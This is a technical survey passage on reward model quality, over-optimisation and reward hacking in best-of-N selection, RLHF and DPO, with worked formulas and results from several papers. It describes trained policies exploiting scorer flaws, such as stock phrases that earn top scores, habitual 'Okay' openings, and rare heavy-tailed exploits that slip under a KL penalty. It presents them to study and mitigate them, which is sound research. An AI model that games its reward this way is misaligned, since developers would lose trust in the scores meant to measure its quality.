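*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfect order is not enough for fast training. For example, suppose a policy writes neighbour notes A and B equally often and almost never writes the threatening note C. One scorer gives the notes 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 2.01, 2 and 0. Both rank the notes correctly, but the second gives almost the same score to A and B, the two notes the policy usually writes, so the policy learns more slowly from it.

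The effect on training follows from the gradient of the expected score:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]=\mathbb E\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]\big\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}$$

The averages and the variance are taken over the policy's own outputs. If those outputs all have nearly the same score, the gradient is nearly zero. The upper limit on the gradient is a hundred times lower with the second scorer than with the first.

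Razin and colleagues show that a small gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, that training with a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. In the proof, the inaccurate scorer gives a high score to one very good output and ranks the rest in the wrong order.

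The experiment treated the scores of the reward model ArmoRM as the truth. Five other reward models learned ArmoRM's preferences from different mixtures of pairs written by the policy and pairs from UltraFeedback. A sixth scorer squeezed ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All the scorers were put on a common scale, and each was then used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a group method that subtracts the average score of the other outputs from each output's score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

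| Scorer | Score variance for the policy | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. In the first couple of passes over the data, one of the trained reward models did better than the true scores. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

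These correlations come from only a few scorers, including one designed to have low variance. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rose together, so we can't tell from those five alone which mattered. The squeezed scorer provides clearer evidence because it differs from the true scores only in the gaps. High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

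GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores the size of the update but enlarges random errors by the same factor. The quantity to consider is therefore the spread in true quality relative to the scoring error.

### Correcting a scorer with a few trusted labels

A developer who has found a bias may be able to afford several hundred human labels, but not a full dataset of them. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine a small human-labelled set with a large set labelled by a cheap scorer. Each training step computes three gradients: g_H from the human labels, g_S from the scorer's labels for the same examples, and G_S from the scorer's labels for the large set. It then uses

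$$\hat g=g_S+a\,(g_H-g_S)+b\,(G_S-g_S)$$

The difference g_H − g_S shows how the scorer's labels mislead training. With a = 1 the correction removes the scorer's bias on average, but it rests on few examples and is noisy. With a = 0 and b = 1, the update uses only the large set and keeps the whole bias. Earlier methods, such as one called PP-SSL, fix a at 1 and adjust only b. ABC-Align adjusts both. If the large set is big enough, the best value of a is

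$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+v/n}$$

where B is the size of the scorer's bias in the gradient, n is the number of human-labelled examples in the step, and v is the variance in the human-label gradient that the scorer's labels cannot predict. With v = 1 and n = 50, a squared bias of 0.18 gives a = 0.9, and one of 0.002 gives a = 0.09. A nearly unbiased scorer is thus left mostly alone, because correcting it would add more noise than it removed.

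In the main test, the researchers trained the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on about 78,000 preference pairs. Only 1% of the pairs kept their human labels. The simulated scorer labelled the rest and got 20% of them wrong at random. ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the human labels alone. With DPO, 5% human labels and 10% wrong labels, the accuracies were 72%, 69% and 64% respectively. ABC-Align also led by 1.5 to 2 points when the researchers trained a model on school maths with GRPO.

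Random scoring errors are easier to handle because they don't favour any one style. A further test used real reward models as the cheap scorers, and their scores differed from human judgements mostly over wordiness and formatting. People labelled 5% of the pairs.

| Cheap scorer | Agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
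| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align leads in every row, but better use of the scorer can't explain the whole lead. The untrained scorer agrees with people no more often than chance, so its labels should contain nothing useful, yet with them ABC-Align still gains five points over human labels alone. Its best result also comes from the second-best scorer. Some of the gain may be a side effect of smoother updates, or variation between runs. The table doesn't show whether the corrected models still favour long answers; that would need a separate test, such as the hard version of RM-Bench.

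The theory requires the human-labelled examples to come from the same distribution as the rest. If they include few pairs in which the shorter answer is better, they will provide little evidence about a bias towards length.

### Checks before trusting a ranking

A developer can make the following measurements on a fixed set of outputs. How much error is acceptable depends on the use.

1. Score some outputs several times to estimate σ. Even without any bias, the chance of a wrong order falls below 10% only when the true gap is more than 1.8σ.
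2. Get trusted labels for pairs that the current policy wrote in response to the intended prompts. About 250 pairs are enough to measure an accuracy near 80% to within five percentage points.
3. Calculate accuracy separately for close pairs and wide ones, and compare only outputs to the same prompt.
4. Compare accuracy on pairs where the better output is longer with accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. Do the same for formatting and tone. If the results differ clearly, more ratings from the same scorer won't fix the problem.
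5. Count the ties, which are especially common when agent runs get only a pass or a fail. For pairwise judges, swap the two outputs and count how often the verdict changes.
6. If only the top output will be used, measure how often the scorer finds it in groups of the size planned.
7. Compare the variance of scores across the policy's outputs to one prompt with the variance across repeated ratings of one output. If the two are about equal, the ranking is mostly noise.
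8. For a panel of judges, measure the correlation between their mistakes and check that the panel beats its best member.

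## What happens when selection and training push against the score

A scorer can pass every check on a fixed set of outputs and still fail when a developer uses it for selection or training. Suppose one output in a thousand contains a stock phrase that makes the scorer give its top score regardless of quality. The phrase affects about one pair in 500, so it hardly changes the accuracy on a test of 250 pairs, which has a 61% chance of containing no such output. But if the developer samples 1,000 outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, an output with the phrase wins 63% of the time. Training has the same effect more slowly, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever the reason for their scores. Researchers call it over-optimisation or reward hacking when the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

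### Best-of-16 with a noisy scorer

The mildest kind of scoring error is Gaussian noise that is independent of true quality q. If q is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the scorer orders 75% of pairs correctly.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, which gives the winner of best-of-16 an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Its expected quality follows from the formula for Gaussian quality and error:

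$$\mathbb E[q\mid S]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,S$$

When quality and the scorer's error have equal variances, on average only half of a high score reflects quality. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the scorer made no errors.

| N | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
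| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The score overstates the improvement more and more as N grows, but the improvement is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that under this formula quality must always rise with the score. In their experiments, quality fell while the score rose, so the errors of real reward models can't all be of this mild kind.

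### Light and heavy tails

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that the damage depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Gaussian errors have light tails, so large ones are extremely rare. Errors have heavy tails if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows.

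Suppose an output scores 10, and its score is the sum of its quality and an error. If both are Gaussian with variance 1, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10. If quality is still Gaussian but the density of large errors falls only with the fourth power of their size, a quality of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as an even split, so a large error alone becomes the most likely source of a high score.

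| Score | Expected quality with Gaussian error | Expected quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.1 |

As N grows and the winning scores climb, quality in the heavy-tailed case sinks back towards 0, the average of a random output.

Kwa and colleagues prove both results for a procedure that keeps only outputs above a rising score threshold, which is close to what best-of-N does. Both proofs require quality and error to be independent and average quality to be finite. The proof that quality returns to its starting level also requires the error to meet a slightly stronger condition than having heavy tails, and quality to have sufficiently lighter tails than the error. The proof that quality rises without limit also requires the error's tail to fall faster than any exponential, and quality to have no upper limit.

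Whether the error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy its tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is Gaussian with variance 1. Outputs with a quality between −1 and 1 get a Gaussian error with variance 4, and all others are scored without error. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores go to mediocre outputs. Average quality above the score threshold therefore stops rising as the threshold increases. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the limit is 1, because the better mediocre outputs are still more likely to pass the threshold.

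The KL penalty does not solve the problem of heavy tails, because a policy can raise its mean score as far as one likes while the penalty approaches zero and almost every output stays the same. Suppose that the reference policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the reference 99% of the time and otherwise writes outputs that score above 1,000, which the reference does once in a billion times. Those outputs average 1,500 points, so the policy's mean score rises by 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If the policy instead departs from the reference only once in 100,000 times, to write outputs that score above a million, the mean score still rises by 15 but the divergence falls to 0.0003.

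This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both score and divergence. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat were roughly Gaussian. When they searched for token sequences that the model overrates, they found some with higher scores, but these were so improbable that a policy producing one 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and a mean score less than 0.03 higher. A sample of 16,000 can't rule out an exploit that appears once in a million outputs, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Still, heavy tails are probably not the usual reason for over-optimisation in such models. Kwa and colleagues suspect the reason is dependence, where the outputs that a reward model overrates also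 tend to be bad.

### The first over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than people could supply, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used each proxy either to pick the best of n outputs or to train a policy with PPO, and tracked the gold model's scores for the resulting outputs.

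The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16. If the gold score peaked at n = 16, it would return to its starting level at about n = 4,200 under the formula. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to zero at 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

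Larger proxies and more data raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly learned anything. A larger policy gained less from optimisation against the proxy and peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so divergence is not a reliable way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. With PPO, the KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

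DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. Win rates again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, the best model often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data. Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model and mildest with IPO. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the fall.

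Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs missing from the data. Suppose two raters disagree about outputs 1 and 2, and nobody has judged output 3. If the reference policy produces all three equally often, DPO's loss is lowest for any policy that keeps outputs 1 and 2 equally likely, including one that almost always produces output 3. This is the likelihood drift described earlier. Output 3 may be worse than both.

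### How far a given amount of data can go

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking the curves to the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

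$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The part with M has a simple origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of n Gaussian draws is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Beyond those responses, the data give no grounds for choosing.

The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, so the number of samples, N, can grow roughly in proportion to M. The resulting gain in reward grows very slowly.

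Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score over values of N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The log M curve fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy, but the advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. Neither experiment with a gold model includes the mistakes people make.

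### Coverage

The average error of a scorer also says little about its error on the outputs that selection favours. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe the connection through coverage, which measures how well the reference policy's samples represent those of a better policy π*:

$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

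High values of C mean poor coverage. A policy that always writes note A has C = 5 if the reference policy writes that note 20% of the time, and C = 100 if the reference writes it only 1% of the time.

Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the reference policy's outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of choosing outputs and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there are cases in which the method falls short of π* by at least

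$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, that is 0.25 points. A mean squared error of 0.01 could mean that every score is off by 0.1, or that 99% of scores are exactly right and the rest are off by a full point. If the better policy would write those rare outputs, we can't use the low average error to judge how accurately they are scored.

Best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the score's mean squared error under that policy is ε², the mean squared error among the winners is therefore at most Nε². At N = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the typical error on a winner can be as large as 1. A large N finds good outputs that the reference policy rarely writes, but it also allows larger errors. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal only if coverage is good for every output of the better policy,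 not just on average.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals the trained policy's own C minus 1. Under this penalty, the optimal policy raises an output's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas under a KL penalty the probability can grow exponentially with the score. The method does this by sampling and rejecting outputs, without training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-N's accuracy eventually fell as N grew, while the new method's levelled off. The developer still has to set the strength of the penalty.

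### Choosing N from logged results

A developer who keeps ordinary best-of-N has to decide how large to make N, and can't use the score to decide because it always rises with N. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates true quality for each N from a log that contains one output per prompt and its real outcome, such as whether the answer was correct.

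The estimate weights each logged output by N q^{N−1}, the factor given earlier for best-of-N, where q is the output's score quantile. For best-of-16, a logged output at the 95th percentile has a weight of 7.4, and a median one has a weight near zero. Each logged output's quantile is found by comparing its score with the scores of extra samples from the model, whose outcomes needn't be known. Using a second model to predict outcomes reduces the estimate's noise, and the logged outcomes are used to correct that model's errors.

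N can then be chosen in two ways. One takes the N with the highest estimate. The other, the safe rule, calculates a lower confidence limit on the improvement for each N and takes the N with the highest limit, or uses a single sample if no limit is above zero. In a test on GSM8K, the log covered 3,973 prompts and N could go up to 256. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single sample. The last two columns show how often each rule made accuracy worse in 100 repetitions.

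| Model and scorer | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Safe rule | Harm, highest estimate | Harm, safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, OASST | 4.23 | 4.51 | 3.98 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 | 53% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 | 73% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Skywork | 23.71 | 22.91 | 20.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 15.92 | 15.07 | 14.12 | 0% | 0% |
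| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.23 | 0% | 0% |

The OASST scorer improves Gemma's results but worsens Qwen's, so an N that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. With the better Skywork scorer, the safe rule is too cautious and misses between 0.9 and 3.1 points of the available improvement.

The theory limits harm to 5% of cases in large samples, but the safe rule caused harm in 12% and 14% of repetitions for two of the models. At N = 256, only outputs near the very top count, and the 3,973 prompts carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, so the confidence limits are too optimistic. Schweisthal and colleagues found that residual harm roughly doubled when they allowed N up to 512.

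### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, try to catch exploits while training is under way. Their method, Dynalize, works alongside a reward model fitted to human preferences:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour.
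2. It may add one new penalty, written as a description of the habit.
3. A smaller model checks every new output against the current list. Each match takes 0.5 off the output's reward.
4. The software removes penalties that the sampled outputs no longer trigger.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. One was writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient, tested with the MindEval benchmark, and the other was writing short stories, tested with EQ-Bench.

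| Training | MindEval, best | MindEval, late | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The reward model gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties, even as their benchmark results declined. The share of their counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training nearly every story they wrote contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

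Much of the late advantage of using penalties comes from avoiding this decline. On MindEval the late gap is 0.45 points, and stopping the ordinary run at its peak would recover 0.30. But a developer would need a benchmark or other trusted measure to find that peak, and the best results with penalties were still higher on both tasks.

The timing of a penalty matters because it works only while some outputs still avoid the penalised habit. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. If all 16 outputs for a prompt begin with "Okay" and lose 0.5 points, the average also falls by 0.5 and the penalty cancels out.

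Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. Its original training set had 30,000 pairs, and they added about 15,000 that targeted the discovered habits, then started training again. The policy's benchmark results rose and fell as before, and its habits were mostly new. The reward model's test accuracy had risen only from 78.5% to 78.6%. Training on conversations of several turns, in which the policy's repetition was visible to the reward model, didn't prevent the decline either.

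### Do ranks or win rates protect against this?

Applying an increasing transformation to a score doesn't change which output scores highest. Best-of-N therefore picks the same output whether it uses positive scores directly or their squares, logarithms, ranks or win rates.

In training, the transformation changes how much a scoring error affects the policy. Suppose the reference policy writes a nonsense note 0.1% of the time and a faulty scorer gives it 300 points, far above notes A, B and C. With raw scores and a β of 0.1, the optimal policy almost always writes the nonsense note. With the quantile as the reward and many other possible notes, it writes the nonsense note about 1% of the time. The quantile limits the effect of the error in this way as long as the reference policy stays fixed.

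If the developer makes each trained policy the new reference, the nonsense note's share rises from 1% to 10% in the second round, 73% in the third and over 99.9% in the fourth. The quantile slows this rise but does not stop it, because the note still ranks first in every round. Images still darkened, but less, after Pref-GRPO switched to win rates, which fits this account. QRPO's weak link between length and implicit reward would also fit, and it cannot come from reordering the scores.

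Limiting the reward also prevents the extreme failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, because no rare output can then contribute an enormous score. They warn, however, that some large values are accurate. A trading agent whose rewards stop at a fixed limit has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

A pairwise judge may rank the outputs differently from the original scorer. If it ranks the nonsense note below sensible ones, training will suppress the note. That protection comes from the judge being more accurate than the scorer, and the judge may have weaknesses of its own that training will exploit.

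### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | The scorer is reliable near the reference policy, and its errors have light tails |
| Early stopping | A trusted measure can show when quality peaks |
| Fresh labels on current outputs | The people or models who label them notice the exploit |
| Several scorers | The scorers make different mistakes |
| Choosing N by estimate | The log has true outcomes for the same model and similar prompts |
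| Evolving penalties | A language model can recognise the exploit and describe it before it takes over |

Early stopping and a good choice of N limit the effect of a scorer's flaws without correcting them. A KL penalty does much the same if Gao and colleagues' result holds more widely. Fresh labels can correct the scorer on the kinds of output the policy now produces most often. Under the fitted formula for reinforcement learning, dividing training into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, would let the policy move k times as far from its starting point before quality peaks. Gao and colleagues assume that every new reward model is as good as the first, and they expect the formula to stop holding when the stages become very short. Fresh labels wouldn't remove the random error in the best-of-16 example.

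Baldo and colleagues' failed repair is weak evidence against collecting fresh labels, because they retrained the reward model only once and took their new pairs from the list of penalties and the old reward model's scores, not from people judging the current outputs. The failure does show that a list of known exploits is not enough to protect a reward model from new ones.

Averaging several scorers helps only to the extent that their errors differ, as with the panels of judges described earlier. In the best-of-16 example, averaging four scorers with independent errors raises the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.58. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four scorers raise it only to 1.39, and adding more cannot raise it above 1.44. As a policy trains against the average, more of its remaining high scores will come from errors that the scorers share.
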